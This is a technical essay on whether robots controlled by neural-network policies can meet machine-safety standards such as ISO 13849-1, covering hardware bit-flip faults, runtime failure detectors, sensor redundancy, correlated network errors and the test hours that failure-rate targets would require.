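The effect of a flipped bit on a robot depends heavily on which bit flips. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) flipped bits in the stored weights of several VLAs that control robot arms. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did the same to the network in openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and ran it in a driving simulator. Both papers compared random flips with flips that a search program selected to do the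 most damage.

| System | Measure | No faults | Random flips | Chosen flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated arm | Tasks completed | 88% | 80% (300 flips) | 0% (3 flips) |
| π0.5, physical arm | Tasks completed | 14 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 0 of 20 (100 flips) |
| openpilot, simulated car | Drives with a forward-collision hazard | 0% | 0.5% (double flip) | 42% (double flip, timed) |

In a related model, OpenVLA-OFT, 300 random bit flips moved the commanded action by about half a percent of its normal size, while three chosen flips moved it by slightly more than its full size. These models stored their weights as 8-bit integers, which limits how far one flip can change a weight. With a floating-point format, ten or more random flips produced values that were not numbers. Ordinary software can detect those immediately, but a corrupted integer is still a plausible weight.

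The random column is the relevant one for hardware failure rates because cosmic rays, unlike attackers, flip bits at random. But it gives very little information about detection. Zhao and colleagues put the number of possible double flips in a production driving system at more than 53 billion, and random sampling finds hardly any dangerous ones on which to test a diagnostic. Searching for dangerous flips finds many, but nobody knows how often they would occur in service. ECC avoids this problem because it works equally well wherever a flip occurs. It cannot repair the double flips that Zhao and colleagues used, but detecting them and stopping the machine is enough for DC.

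Errors in arithmetic are harder to catch than errors in memory. In *CREATE*, Xie, Wan and colleagues (2026) injected random bit errors into the calculations of JARVIS-1, a Minecraft-playing agent in which a large language model plans and a small network controls each movement. The agent's success collapsed at about one error in 50 million bits in the planner, and at about one in 10,000 in the controller. The controller tolerates more errors because it runs at every step and can correct itself at the next one, while one garbled plan misdirects hundreds of steps.

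Xie and colleagues propose a range check, a small circuit that zeroes any result too large to be genuine. At one error in 100,000 bits, it raised the planner's success on one task from 0 to 85 percent and added about 0.1 percent to the chip's power consumption. Running every calculation twice and comparing the results was also reliable but used at least twice the energy. The range check misses any error small enough to look normal, and the study measured how well the agent recovered but not what share of errors the circuit caught, which a certifier would need to know.

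Hardware faults in the computer that runs a learned policy are expensive to address, but a manufacturer that uses ECC and duplicated computation can argue for a diagnostic coverage figure much as it would for any other safety computer.

### Wrong outputs from working hardware

A network that has stopped learning gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, concludes that its errors are systematic. They have a probability only because the inputs do:

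$$\Pr(f(x) \neq y) = \sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr(x)$$

Here f(x) is the network's output for input x, and y is the correct output. The indicator is 1 when the network is wrong and 0 when it is right, and Pr(x) is how often x occurs in use. A policy that fails only at glass doors has a failure rate of zero in a building without them and a high one in a modern office with many of them. Omron similarly objects to rating AI systems because functional safety assumes a constant failure rate during a component's working life, but a network's error probability changes with what it encounters.

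A failure rate may still be possible. Aviation has so far set numerical failure targets only for hardware, and Pai proposes a way to extend them to learned components. The example is a camera system that warns pilots about No Entry signs on the ground at airports. Pai allows the warning to be lost once in a thousand flight hours, assigns part of that allowance to signs the network misses, and derives a limit on misses per image. The calculation assumes an average of two signs per four-hour flight. A similar calculation for a warehouse robot would need a figure for how often it encounters kneeling people in poor light.

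### How runtime failure detectors work

If policy errors had a rate, diagnostic coverage would also require a test that detects them. The candidates are runtime failure detectors, which compute a score at every step and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Researchers have developed most of them for robot arms.

Some detectors compute an out-of-distribution score, which measures how much the current input differs from those in successful runs. RND, for example, trains one network on successful runs to imitate a second, fixed network. The score is the imitation error, which grows on unfamiliar inputs. Such detectors can flag unfamiliar inputs that are harmless and miss hazards that look familiar, such as a glass door.

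Other detectors look for disagreement among actions. STAC samples many possible plans from the policy and measures how far they diverge where successive plans overlap in time. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, use a cheaper version that needs only one plan at a time:

$$c_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \left\| a_{t-1}^{K+j} - a_t^{j} \right\|_2$$

The robot executes K actions before planning again. The formula compares the old and new plans' actions for each of the next M moments. A large value suggests that the policy is inconsistent. The navigation policy StreamVLN carries out its whole plan before making another, so its plans have no overlap to compare. A policy can also be consistently wrong, and Pham and colleagues found that the scores of navigation policies did not reliably predict collisions.

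A detector can instead learn from failures. SAFE trains a small network on the policy's internal activations, recorded during successful and failed runs. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) combines two networks that do not need the policy's internals. One assesses the current camera images, and the other predicts how the scene will develop if the robot carries out the proposed actions. Either network can raise an alarm on its own.

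Many of these detectors set their thresholds by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses successful runs the detector has not trained on:

$$\delta_t = \mu_t + q_{1-\alpha}\, m_t$$

The average score of successful runs at time t is μ, and m reflects how much those scores vary. The factor q is the smallest for which a share 1 − α of the held-out successful runs never crosses the threshold. With α at 0.05, about one successful run in twenty should cause a false alarm. The method therefore limits false alarms but gives no guarantee about the share of failures detected, which DC measures. Even the limit on false alarms no longer holds if conditions in service differ from those in the calibration runs.

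### Detection rates, false alarms and warning time

Liu and colleagues compared nine detectors on simulated household tasks with two policies, π0 and OpenVLA. The figures below are averages over five threshold settings. The false-alarm rates are derived from the paper's detection counts and balanced accuracies. The timing column shows how long before or after the start of the failure the alarm came on average, as a share of the whole run.

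| Detector | What it measures | Failures detected, π0 | False alarms, π0 | Alarm time, π0 | Failures detected, OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | Disagreement among plans | 94% | 78% | 7.6% before | – |
| Diff-DAgger | Uncertainty in generating actions | 99% | 93% | 12.0% before | – |
| ACCEL | Uncertainty in generating actions | 77% | 22% | 11.8% after | – |
| RND | Unfamiliar input | 84% | 9% | 4.4% after | 67% |
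| LogpZO | Unfamiliar input | 84% | 12% | 9.7% after | 30% |
| FIPER | Unfamiliar input and action uncertainty | 85% | 12% | 17.7% after | 68% |
| SAFE-MLP | Policy's internal activations | 84% | 11% | 1.9% after | 49% |
| SAFE-LSTM | Policy's internal activations | 90% | 16% | 5.7% after | 16% |
| ReAP | Images and proposed actions | 78% | 5% | 4.5% before | 81% |

Diff-DAgger detected nearly every failure because it raised an alarm on nearly every run. Of the three detectors that gave advance warning on π0, only ReAP also let most successful runs finish without an alarm, and it missed more than a fifth of the failures. Its warnings came on average about 24 control steps before the failure began, in a run of 535. On OpenVLA it detected slightly more failures but also flagged 27 percent of the successful runs. The lead times exclude missed failures, and they are approximate because Liu and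 colleagues had a vision-language model estimate when each failure began.

Detectors that warn earlier tend to be less accurate. SAFE's original training labels mark every step of a failed run as a failure, including the early steps before anything has gone wrong. When Liu and colleagues used labels that rise gradually towards the end of the run, SAFE-MLP's average first alarm on OpenVLA moved from 93 to 64 percent of the way through the run, counting missed failures as 100 percent. Its balanced accuracy, the mean of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without an alarm, fell from 0.80 to 0.69.

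Performance also fell on new tasks. ReAP's balanced accuracy on OpenVLA was 0.77 when training covered all ten tasks, but 0.68 on three tasks left out of training, even though Liu and colleagues set the thresholds using successful runs of those three tasks. Random alarms would score 0.5.

*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested SAFE on a physical arm running π0 after changing the objects, lighting and clutter. SAFE's F1 score, which combines the share of failures detected with the share of alarms that were correct, averaged 0.41 over a range of thresholds. A constant alarm, which predicts failure on every run, would have scored 0.73 because more than half of the runs failed. Training and calibrating SAFE on deliberately altered scenes raised its score to 0.54, still below the constant alarm. With another policy, π0-FAST, the same training and calibration raised SAFE's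 score slightly above the constant alarm's.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports much better figures for Sentinel, which combines STAC with a vision-language model that checks the robot's progress. Sentinel detected over 97 percent of unknown failures in its tests. The tasks and policies differ from those of Liu and colleagues, so the results do not contradict each other, but they show how far the detection rate depends on the choice of test.

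In *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) had three general-purpose vision-language models label 34,912 frames from recorded mobile robot drives as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. Qwen classified the frames best overall, but InternVL gave better early warnings in several configurations, so choosing the most accurate model could result in later warnings. The recordings cannot show whether the robot would have stopped in time, because the models did not control it.

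### Can a detection rate stand in for DC?

The figures look like DC, since each is a share of failures detected. But Ma and colleagues label a step as a failure when the robot no longer makes meaningful progress, for instance because it has missed the object or is standing idle. In functional safety, standing idle is usually a safe failure. Under their labels, a run in which the robot knocks someone's arm and then puts the bowl in the right place counts as a success, and an alarm during that run would count as false.

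Even with the right definition, diagnostic coverage depends on the mix of failures. Suppose a detector catches 99 percent of errors caused by clutter and 40 percent of those caused by unusual lighting. On a test set with equal numbers of both, it catches about 70 percent. At a site where lighting causes nine errors in ten, it would catch 46 percent. A contactor's DC is calculated from a list of failure modes and their rates. Nobody has such a list for a network that processes camera images, and moving to a new site can change the proportions.

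The tests are also small. A detector would have to catch 299 failures in a row to show with 95 percent confidence that it catches at least 99 percent of them. One physical task in the ReAP study had 40 test runs with a policy that succeeds half the time, which gives about 20 failures. Catching all 20 would show, with the same confidence, only that the detector catches at least 86 percent. More runs would solve this only if the different kinds of failure occurred in the same proportions as in service.

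Timing is a deeper problem. In a two-channel circuit, a welded contactor does no harm by itself. The other contactor can still cut the power, so the diagnostics have time to find the fault before a second one occurs. But a policy that steers towards a person is dangerous immediately, and its detector would have to act fast enough to prevent the hazard, as ISO 13849-1 requires of tests made when the safety function is called on. On π0, six of the nine detectors in the table raised the alarm, on average, after the failure had begun, which might be too late to count as detection.

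A designer could lower the threshold until the detector caught almost everything, and the false alarms would not reduce DC. But there would be many of them, as Diff-DAgger shows. Even at ReAP's false alarm rate of 5 percent, a robot that made a hundred trips a day would stop unnecessarily about five times a day.

### A calculation with both kinds of failure

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the policy's computer has dangerous hardware faults at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour and its diagnostics detect 99 percent of them. Suppose also that the policy makes dangerous errors at 10⁻³ per hour, about one every six weeks of continuous operation, and a failure detector catches 90 percent of them in time. The undetected dangerous failures per hour are then:

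$$10^{-6} \times 0.01 + 10^{-3} \times 0.10 = 10^{-8} + 10^{-4} \approx 10^{-4}$$

The ceiling for PL d is 10⁻⁶, so the total is about 100 times too high. It is slightly too high even for PL a. The hardware contributes one part in ten thousand of the total, so even perfect hardware diagnostics would not noticeably reduce it.

The combined DC is 90 percent, which ISO 13849-1 classes as medium and allows in many PL d designs. But DC is only the fraction of dangerous failures that are detected, and the underlying failure rate here is so high that the rate of undetected failures is still too high. To bring that rate below 10⁻⁶, the detector would have to catch more than 99.9 percent of the policy's errors, or the policy would have to make them less than a hundredth as often.

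Neither rate for the policy was measured, and adding them this way does not follow ISO 13849-1, because its PFHD covers only random hardware failures. A rate of one dangerous error per thousand hours may also be too low, given how often the robot in the MEMVLN trials touched something.

### Coverage for the safety channel alone

Many engineers would say that the policy needs no diagnostic coverage if a separate channel protects people, as on the MiR600, so there is no need to calculate it. Omron takes the same position and would confine AI to functions that are not safety-related.

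Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, apply the idea to learned policies for robot arms. They treat the policy as untrusted and use a conventional program to check its planned motion up to a thousand times a second. The program calculates everywhere the arm and any nearby person could be before the arm can stop. If the two regions overlap where contact is not allowed, the arm brakes along its planned path. DC then applies to the sensors, the computer that runs the check and the circuit that stops the motors, all of which have failures an engineer can list.

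This seems the better route wherever it is available, and the detector results suggest that the alternative is far off. But it works only for hazards that the separate channel can sense. A laser scanner that sweeps a plane near the floor does not detect a tabletop at chest height, so it cannot prevent a policy from steering the robot under one. The proof by Römer and colleagues also assumes that the measured positions of people are accurate to within a known limit. A rated laser scanner can support that assumption. If a neural network locates people in camera images, the assumption requires a known limit on the network's errors, and a person the network misses has no measured position.

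## Do a learned policy's cameras count as redundant sensors?

ISO 13849-1 defines redundancy by channels rather than sensors. A channel runs from the sensor through the logic to the part that cuts the power. Two channels are redundant only if each can stop the robot after the other has failed. StreamVLN, MEMVLN and GlanceNav each use a single colour camera, so they have no second sensor. Other robots carry several cameras, but if all of them feed one network, they form one channel from the network onwards.

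### What Categories 3 and 4 require

According to a handbook on the 2015 edition of the standard by the German accident insurers' research institute (IFA, 2017), the rule that protection must keep working after a single fault does not strictly require two channels. A component that can only fail safely would also meet the rule, as would a single channel with monitoring that reacts fast enough through its own shut-off path.

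An engineer draws the design as a block diagram, with the blocks of each channel in series and the channels in parallel. The safety function works as long as every block in at least one channel works. The channels also monitor each other by comparing signals, and the comparison has to reveal a fault in one channel before the other fails. For relays and contactors, IFA gives a minimum of one test a month for PL e and one a year for PL d in Category 3.

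IFA also gives the points for each measure on the standard's common-cause checklist:

| Measure | Points |
|---|---|
| Protection against contamination or electromagnetic interference | 25 |
| Different technologies, designs or physical principles in the channels | 20 |
| Physically separate signal paths | 15 |
| Protection against overloads | 15 |
| Protection against other environmental conditions | 10 |
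| Well-tried components | 5 |
| Failure analysis during development | 5 |
| Training for designers and maintenance staff | 5 |

Each measure earns all its points or none, and 65 points are enough to pass. Two identical cameras, each with its own computer and its own copy of the same network, would lose the 20 points for diversity and probably the 5 for well-tried components, but they could still pass with 75. No measure concerns training data, so the score doesn't reflect that both copies overlook the same people.

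Engineers often express common-cause failures as a share, β, of a channel's dangerous failure rate. In the standard's simplified chart, the pass mark of 65 points corresponds to an assumed hardware β of 2 percent. IFA warns that the benefit of redundancy is almost gone when β is 10 percent or more. Ding and colleagues nevertheless use 10 percent as a cautious value when they check their emergency stop against IEC 62061. Designers usually score each subsystem separately, as DGUV explains, so a good score for the contactors does not make up for a poor one for the cameras.

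### One network is one channel

In the block diagram, the cameras are in parallel, but the network comes after them in series. If the computer running the network fails, the robot can't use the images from any of the cameras, so adding cameras doesn't give it a second path to a stop. More cameras do widen the robot's view, and may show it a person whom a shelf hides from one angle.

The network combines the cameras' images internally and outputs one movement, so there is no second output to compare it with that could reveal a fault. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test ...*, point out that engineers must test a network that fuses all the sensors as a whole, because they cannot measure the failure rates of separate subsystems and combine them.

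Running two copies of the software on one computer would not help much, because according to IFA this arrangement generally does not tolerate hardware faults. Two computers running the network with identical weights would tolerate hardware faults, but the two networks would still make the same errors.

The policy also cannot cut the power, so it does not count as a second channel for personnel detection, even if it usually steers around people.

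### The cost of shared misses

Suppose a designer builds two separate person detectors and has the robot stop if either detects someone. Each misses 1 person in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both miss the same person 1 time in 1,000,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each detector's misses have a cause that affects both, such as low sun behind the person:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = 0.1 \times 10^{-3} + (0.9 \times 10^{-3})^2 \approx 10^{-4}$$

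The pair misses about 1 person in 10,000. Adding the second detector cut misses by a factor of 10, but would have cut them by a factor of 1,000 if the two detectors failed independently. Nearly all of the remaining misses come from the tenth that the detectors share, so reducing the other misses would hardly change the result.

Gottschalk and colleagues derive a general version for two detectors with the same small miss rate p:

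$$p_{\text{pair}} \approx \rho\,p + p^2$$

ρ is the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if they always happen together. To get close to 1 in 1,000,000, the designer would need a correlation of about 0.001.

If the two detectors were certain to fail independently, about 3,700 tests of each without a miss would support the claim of 1 in 1,000,000 with 95 percent confidence. But Gottschalk and colleagues show that demonstrating such a low correlation takes roughly as much data as testing the pair directly, or about three million examples here. Redundancy therefore saves little testing unless there is some other reason to expect independence, such as sensors that work on different physical principles.

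### How often networks fail on the same inputs

Measured correlations are far above 0.001. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to classify handwritten letters and photographs of ten kinds of object. When both networks in a pair had the same training data, the correlation between their errors was 0.71 for the letters and about 0.74 for the photographs. Separate training data reduced the correlations to about 0.58 and 0.65. Changing the architecture or the method of setting the initial weights made almost no difference.

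By the formula above, with a correlation of 0.58 the pair would miss about 1 person in 1,700, which is not much better than one detector. This is only an illustration, because the networks in the study were wrong on 9 to 34 percent of images, and nobody knows whether much better detectors would have the same correlation. Gottschalk and colleagues also trained networks to make uncorrelated errors, but those networks were less accurate.

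*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) tested full object detectors in a driving simulator. In one arrangement, one detector, YOLOv8n, processed the images from up to five cameras separately. In the other, up to five different detectors processed the image from one camera. The table gives the share of objects that every version got wrong, counting false detections as well as misses.

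| Versions | Same detector, different cameras | Different detectors, same camera |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% | 19.4% |
| 2 | 15.5% | 9.6% |
| 3 | 13.3% | 6.8% |
| 4 | 11.4% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 9.7% | 4.4% |

A second detector design helped more than a second camera, and about as much as four extra cameras. The cameras were only 30 cm apart, and Nagao and Machida scored them all against the objects visible from the middle one, which put the outer ones at a disadvantage. Two detectors from the same family, YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n, shared errors on 15.6 percent of objects, compared with 7.1 percent for the less similar FCOS and SSD.

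These percentages are the best that any rule for combining the outputs could achieve. A real rule also has to deal with false detections. When Nagao and Machida accepted every object that any of the five cameras reported, the usual accuracy score, mAP, fell from 0.52 to 0.39.

It may also become harder to find models that fail differently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models often gave the same wrong answer, and that agreement was higher among more accurate models and among those from the same developer. The study used text questions, but vision-language-action models start from pretrained models of this kind, so policies from different robot companies could inherit the same weaknesses.

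### Camera and lidar

A camera and a lidar (a laser sensor that measures distances in three dimensions) should share fewer failures than two cameras. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same recorded drives and checked which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found. The last column below multiplies the two miss rates, which gives the share of objects both detectors would miss if their failures were independent.

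| Objects | Camera missed | Lidar missed | Both missed | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10 to 30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| Cars, all distances | 42.6% | 28.3% | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Pedestrians, all distances | 57.9% | 50.8% | 37.1% | 29.4% |

Within 10 m, the figures imply a correlation of about 0.16, much lower than the correlation between Gottschalk's image classifiers. At that correlation, both sensors in the worked example would miss about 1 person in 6,200. Using sensors that work on different physical principles clearly helps, but the rate is still far above 1 in 1,000,000.

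Distance explains part of the correlation, because a distant pedestrian covers few pixels and also returns few laser points. Cao and colleagues' miss rates, which look alarming for a safety function, include objects that the detector found but whose boxes it placed too inaccurately. A robot might well have stopped for some of the people counted as missed.

The same data show a problem for cross-monitoring. Within 10 m, exactly one of the two detectors found the object in 23.9 percent of cases. A mismatch between the two signals from the MiR600's stop button means something is broken, but two working detectors often disagree. A robot that treated every mismatch as a fault would hardly move, while one that tolerated mismatches would lose a way to detect a failed channel.

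Camera and lidar can also fail together because of how they are mounted. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes calibration faults, in which the software has the wrong position or angle for a sensor. Each sensor still appears to work normally, but the objects it reports are in the wrong place, and giving more weight to one sensor does not correct the offset. Sensor failures are more independent in isolated conditions such as direct sunlight, which blinds a camera while a radar continues to measure distances.

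### What a safety-rated sensor has to show

PFHD covers a sensor that breaks, but not one that works correctly and still fails to detect a person. Standards for protective sensors address both kinds of failure.

IEC 61496 sets requirements for how electro-sensitive protective equipment, such as light curtains and laser scanners, handles its own faults. The manufacturer must also state the smallest object the device detects, its detection zone and its response time. Test engineers check these claims with standard test pieces and expose the device to conditions such as interfering light, vibration and electrical disturbance. IEC TS 62998 is a technical specification for safety sensors that existing product standards do not cover well, including combinations of several sensors. Under it, the manufacturer defines what the sensor must detect and in which surroundings, and justifies how dependable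 it is in those surroundings.

Test pieces work well for a laser scanner because its detection depends on a few physical quantities. If it reliably detects a very dark cylinder at the edge of its field, it should also detect a lighter trouser leg of the same width. This reasoning doesn't apply to a neural network, which may recognise a person in dark clothing but miss one in a patterned coat who is bending over a crate.

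A single safety laser scanner can reach PL d because fault detection is built into the device. It doesn't have to recognise people, since it reports any object in its field. But the usual kind misses anything above or below the plane it sweeps, as Machine Design's *Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor* explains. A scanner at leg height may detect a crouching worker's shoes but not the head and torso leaning into the robot's path. It can also miss glass, because the beam may pass through.

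Sonair, a company in Oslo, built its ADAR One sensor to cover that gap. It sends out ultrasound and uses the echoes to locate objects up to 5 m away, across a field of 180 by 180 degrees. The certification body exida approved it for SIL 2 and PL d in June 2026. According to New Equipment Digest's *Sonair's ADAR One Becomes First 3D Sensor Certified for Human-Robot Safety*, the assessment included IEC 61496, and the PFHD is below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. A chain combining the sensor with the controller and contactors from the Siemens example would have a PFHD of at most about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, well within the band for PL d.

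ADAR One has limits too. It cannot detect anything behind another object or beyond its 5 m range. That range is longer than the MiR600's largest protective field, which is just under 3 m, but a faster or heavier robot might need more distance to stop. Ultrasonic sensors in general also receive weaker echoes from soft materials, which absorb sound, and from smooth, angled surfaces, which reflect it away from the sensor.

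A robot with both sensors would have two very different channels only where ADAR One's coverage overlaps the scanner's plane. Above and below that plane, it would have only ADAR One, which may be enough for PL d but does not provide redundancy. Sonair's chief executive, Knut Sandven, told Machine Design that engineers should keep the certified channel independent of AI perception and get redundancy from diversity, "not from stacking more of the same sensor". Sandven sells a sensor that fits this advice, but the measurements by Nagao and Machida also support the advice.

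### Adding redundancy around AI perception

Some researchers want the cameras themselves to perform the safety function. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) describes a prototype with two identical processor boards. Each board has its own memory, power supply and watchdog, and runs a neural network that detects people near a robot. If either board fails, the other continues to provide protection. The boards exchange regular signals to show that they are running, and each measures the other's supply voltages.

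The robot must stop when a person is closer than this distance:

$$d_{\min} = v_{\max} T_{\text{stop}} + 1.5\, d_{\text{brake}}$$

Here v is the highest speed at which the robot and a person can approach each other, T is the time from taking the image to the decision, and d_brake is the robot's longest braking distance. A large language model helped derive this rule from the standard at the design stage, but it is not used while the robot is running.

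Huang and colleagues measured T over 10,000 cycles. It averaged 35 to 40 milliseconds, depending on the scene, and the longest was 58 milliseconds, in which a person walking at 1 m/s covers about 6 cm. This is the longest time they observed, which is not the same as a proven upper limit. They also introduced four kinds of fault:

| Fault | Time to detect | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Neural processor hangs | 2 ms | 0.3 s |
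| Supply voltage drops | 38 ms | 39.5 s |
| Regular signal stops | 52 ms | 39.6 s |
| Sensor fails | 2,010 ms | 1.2 s |

Huang and colleagues set a long threshold to avoid false alarms, so the sensor fault takes two seconds to detect. The same person would walk two metres in that time. The other board is supposed to provide protection during those two seconds, but it can do so only if the fault has not affected both boards.

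Huang and colleagues targeted Category 3 and PL d but do not claim certification, and they do not report a PFHD, a common-cause score or a diagnostic coverage percentage. More importantly, they do not report how often the network misses people. None of the four faults was a wrong detection by a working board. If both boards run the same network on similar images, they will tend to miss the same person.

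The Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems tries to combine detection methods that differ from one another. Its *Person and Object Detection* describes a Safety Net that combines detectors for whole objects and for body parts with depth analysis, motion analysis and a check for unfamiliar inputs. This looks more promising than a second copy of the same network, because depth analysis can reveal an obstacle even if no network recognises it as a person. That should help with unusual poses and partly hidden people.

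All these methods use a calibrated set of cameras, however, so darkness, a dirty lens or a calibration fault could affect several of them together. Fraunhofer IKS says the design reliably detects such difficult cases, but it gives no miss rates for the separate methods or the combination, so readers cannot calculate how much combining the methods improves detection.

Fraunhofer IKS also offers a safety logic that slows the robot for people but not for other machines. This avoids unnecessary stops, but if the software misclassifies a person as a machine, the robot does not slow down. A laser scanner would have stopped the robot for either.

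*Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) proposes a design for orchard robots that separates the channels further. One channel uses lidar to detect high-visibility vests, with an algorithm simple enough to run on a microcontroller. The other uses stereo cameras and a graphics processor to detect any object in a defined space. Both send their results to a safety controller rated PL e, which compares them and can trigger an emergency stop. (Synergistic Simplex, a design for vehicles, similarly pairs learned perception with a simpler, verifiable kind.) The controller's rating does not extend to the orchard robot's detectors. The lidar channel would also miss a worker without a vest, leaving only the cameras to detect them.

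## Can testing or formal proof verify a learned safety function?

If a neural network performed a safety function, such as stopping for people, the robot's manufacturer would have to show that the network almost never fails dangerously. The manufacturer could run the robot long enough to measure the failure rate, or try to prove mathematically that the network cannot give a dangerous output. ISO 13849-1 assigns no failure rate to software, so a measured rate would not earn a Performance Level (PL) by itself. But the standard's bands for the probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFHD) indicate how rare dangerous failures need to be.

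### How many hours of testing

Suppose a robot runs for T hours without a dangerous failure. If such failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none is e^(−λT). The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which a clean test would happen only 5 percent of the time:

$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

To push this bound down to 10⁻⁶ per hour, the ceiling for PL d, the test has to last 3 million hours.

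| Level | Ceiling per hour | Hours without a failure | One robot, day and night | 1,000 robots, day and night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PL a | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| PL b | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 13 days |
| PL c | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 million | 114 years | 6 weeks |
| PL d | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 342 years | 4 months |
| PL e | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,420 years | 3.4 years |

One failure during the test raises the test time required for PL d to about 4.7 million hours, and a second raises it to about 6.3 million.

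A large manufacturer could run a thousand robots for four months. It could collect the hours safely by running the network alongside a certified laser scanner and recording each time the scanner stopped the robot when the network would not have. But the calculation depends on assumptions that are hard to meet.

Test results apply only if later operation resembles the test, with similar sites, lighting and clothing, and with people stepping in front of the robot about as often. A night shift in an empty warehouse adds test hours but hardly tests person detection. A thousand robots in ten warehouses still sample only ten buildings, and the robots all have the same blind spots.

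The network also has to stay the same, because retraining produces a different function, and nobody can assume that earlier test hours apply to it. A company that updates the network's weights every month could not complete a four-month test on any one version.

Finally, the PL d test takes 3 million hours only if observers notice every failure. They may miss one if the network overlooks a kneeling person but the robot happens to turn away. If they catch only one failure in ten, the test needs 30 million hours. A laser scanner used as the reference would not reveal all of the network's errors either, because it would miss anyone outside its scanning plane.

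Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) say in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* that extremely risk-sensitive systems need an infeasible amount of testing, and that failures may still appear in conditions the tests did not cover. For PL d, the second problem seems harder to solve, because a larger fleet supplies more test hours but a new customer's building can still differ from those already tested.

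### From contacts to dangerous failures

Imagine a navigation policy that touches something only once in 1,000 runs of two minutes each. Its contact rate is:

$$\frac{1}{1000 \times 2/60\ \text{hours}} = 0.03 \text{ per hour}$$

This is 30,000 times the ceiling for PL d and 300 times the ceiling for PL a. Even so, a policy this reliable would be unusually good by current standards, since the robot in the MEMVLN trials made contact in nearly half of its runs.

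The comparison gives only a sense of scale, because contacts and dangerous failures are different quantities. A dangerous failure is a loss of protection, whether or not anyone is nearby, so a laser scanner that breaks at night in an empty hall counts as one. Contacts can happen when nothing has failed, such as when someone walks into a parked robot, and many could not injure anyone.

The relationship also depends on the robot's design. On a robot with certified scanners, the scanners prevent most of the contacts the policy would otherwise cause by stopping the robot, about once every 33 hours in this example. Where the policy is the only protection, hitting a person means that the protection failed. If one contact in a thousand involved a person, the rate of these failures would be 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, still 30 times too high for PL d. Nobody has measured what fraction of contacts involve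 a person for current navigation policies.

### From accuracy per image to failures per hour

Developers usually test a vision network image by image, but a safety target covers hours of operation. Pai's airport example, in which a camera system warns pilots about No Entry signs, shows how to get from per-image results to such a target.

The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, and the system has to detect a sign from at most 85 m away. At that speed the aircraft covers about 46 m while the pilot reacts and another 20 m while braking, which leaves a little over a second for detection. The network examines 12 images in its detection window, and the software confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six of them. A sign therefore goes unreported when the network misses it in seven or more. If p is the chance of a miss in one image and the misses are independent, then:

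$$P(\text{sign missed}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{12-i}$$

Pai sets the limit for p at 0.1. The formula then gives 5 × 10⁻⁵, or one missed sign in 20,000, compared with a target of one in 5,000. A network that is wrong on a tenth of all images would meet the target comfortably. (The target is fairly loose, because the pilot is still the main safeguard. It comes from a limit of 10⁻³ lost warnings per flight hour, ten times the ceiling for PL a.)

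For a warehouse robot, the last step would be to multiply the chance of missing a person in one encounter by the number of encounters per hour. With ten encounters an hour, PL d's ceiling allows one miss in ten million encounters. If the robot took 12 images per encounter and had to detect the person in at least six, the formula would allow the network to miss a person in about 4 percent of images.

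That result seems too good because it depends on treating errors as random. This is reasonable for a single image, since errors occur as often as the images that cause them, but not for successive images of the same sign. If low sun hides the sign in one frame, it will probably hide it in the next, and a network without memory will make the same mistake again. The table shows how much this changes the result.

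| How the misses occur | Misses per image | Signs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Independently in each image | 10% | 1 in 20,000 |
| As above, but 1 sign in 1,000 is missed in every image | 10.1% | 1 in 950 |
| All 12 images of a sign are right or wrong together | 10% | 1 in 10 |

The first two networks would look almost identical in an image-by-image test, but only the first meets the target. The third misses it by a factor of 500. In the warehouse, if one encounter in a million involved a coat the network never recognised, the robot would overlook people at ten times the rate allowed for PL d.

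Pai acknowledges that video frames are not independent and defends the assumption as a way to set requirements, not to check them. Checking them requires realistic image sequences. That is a fair defence, but Pai also argues that random errors lie between perfect behaviour and consistent failure, so any network verified to meet the requirements will meet the safety target. This does not hold for the limit on misses per image, as the third row shows. The separate limit on missed signs is the requirement that protects people.

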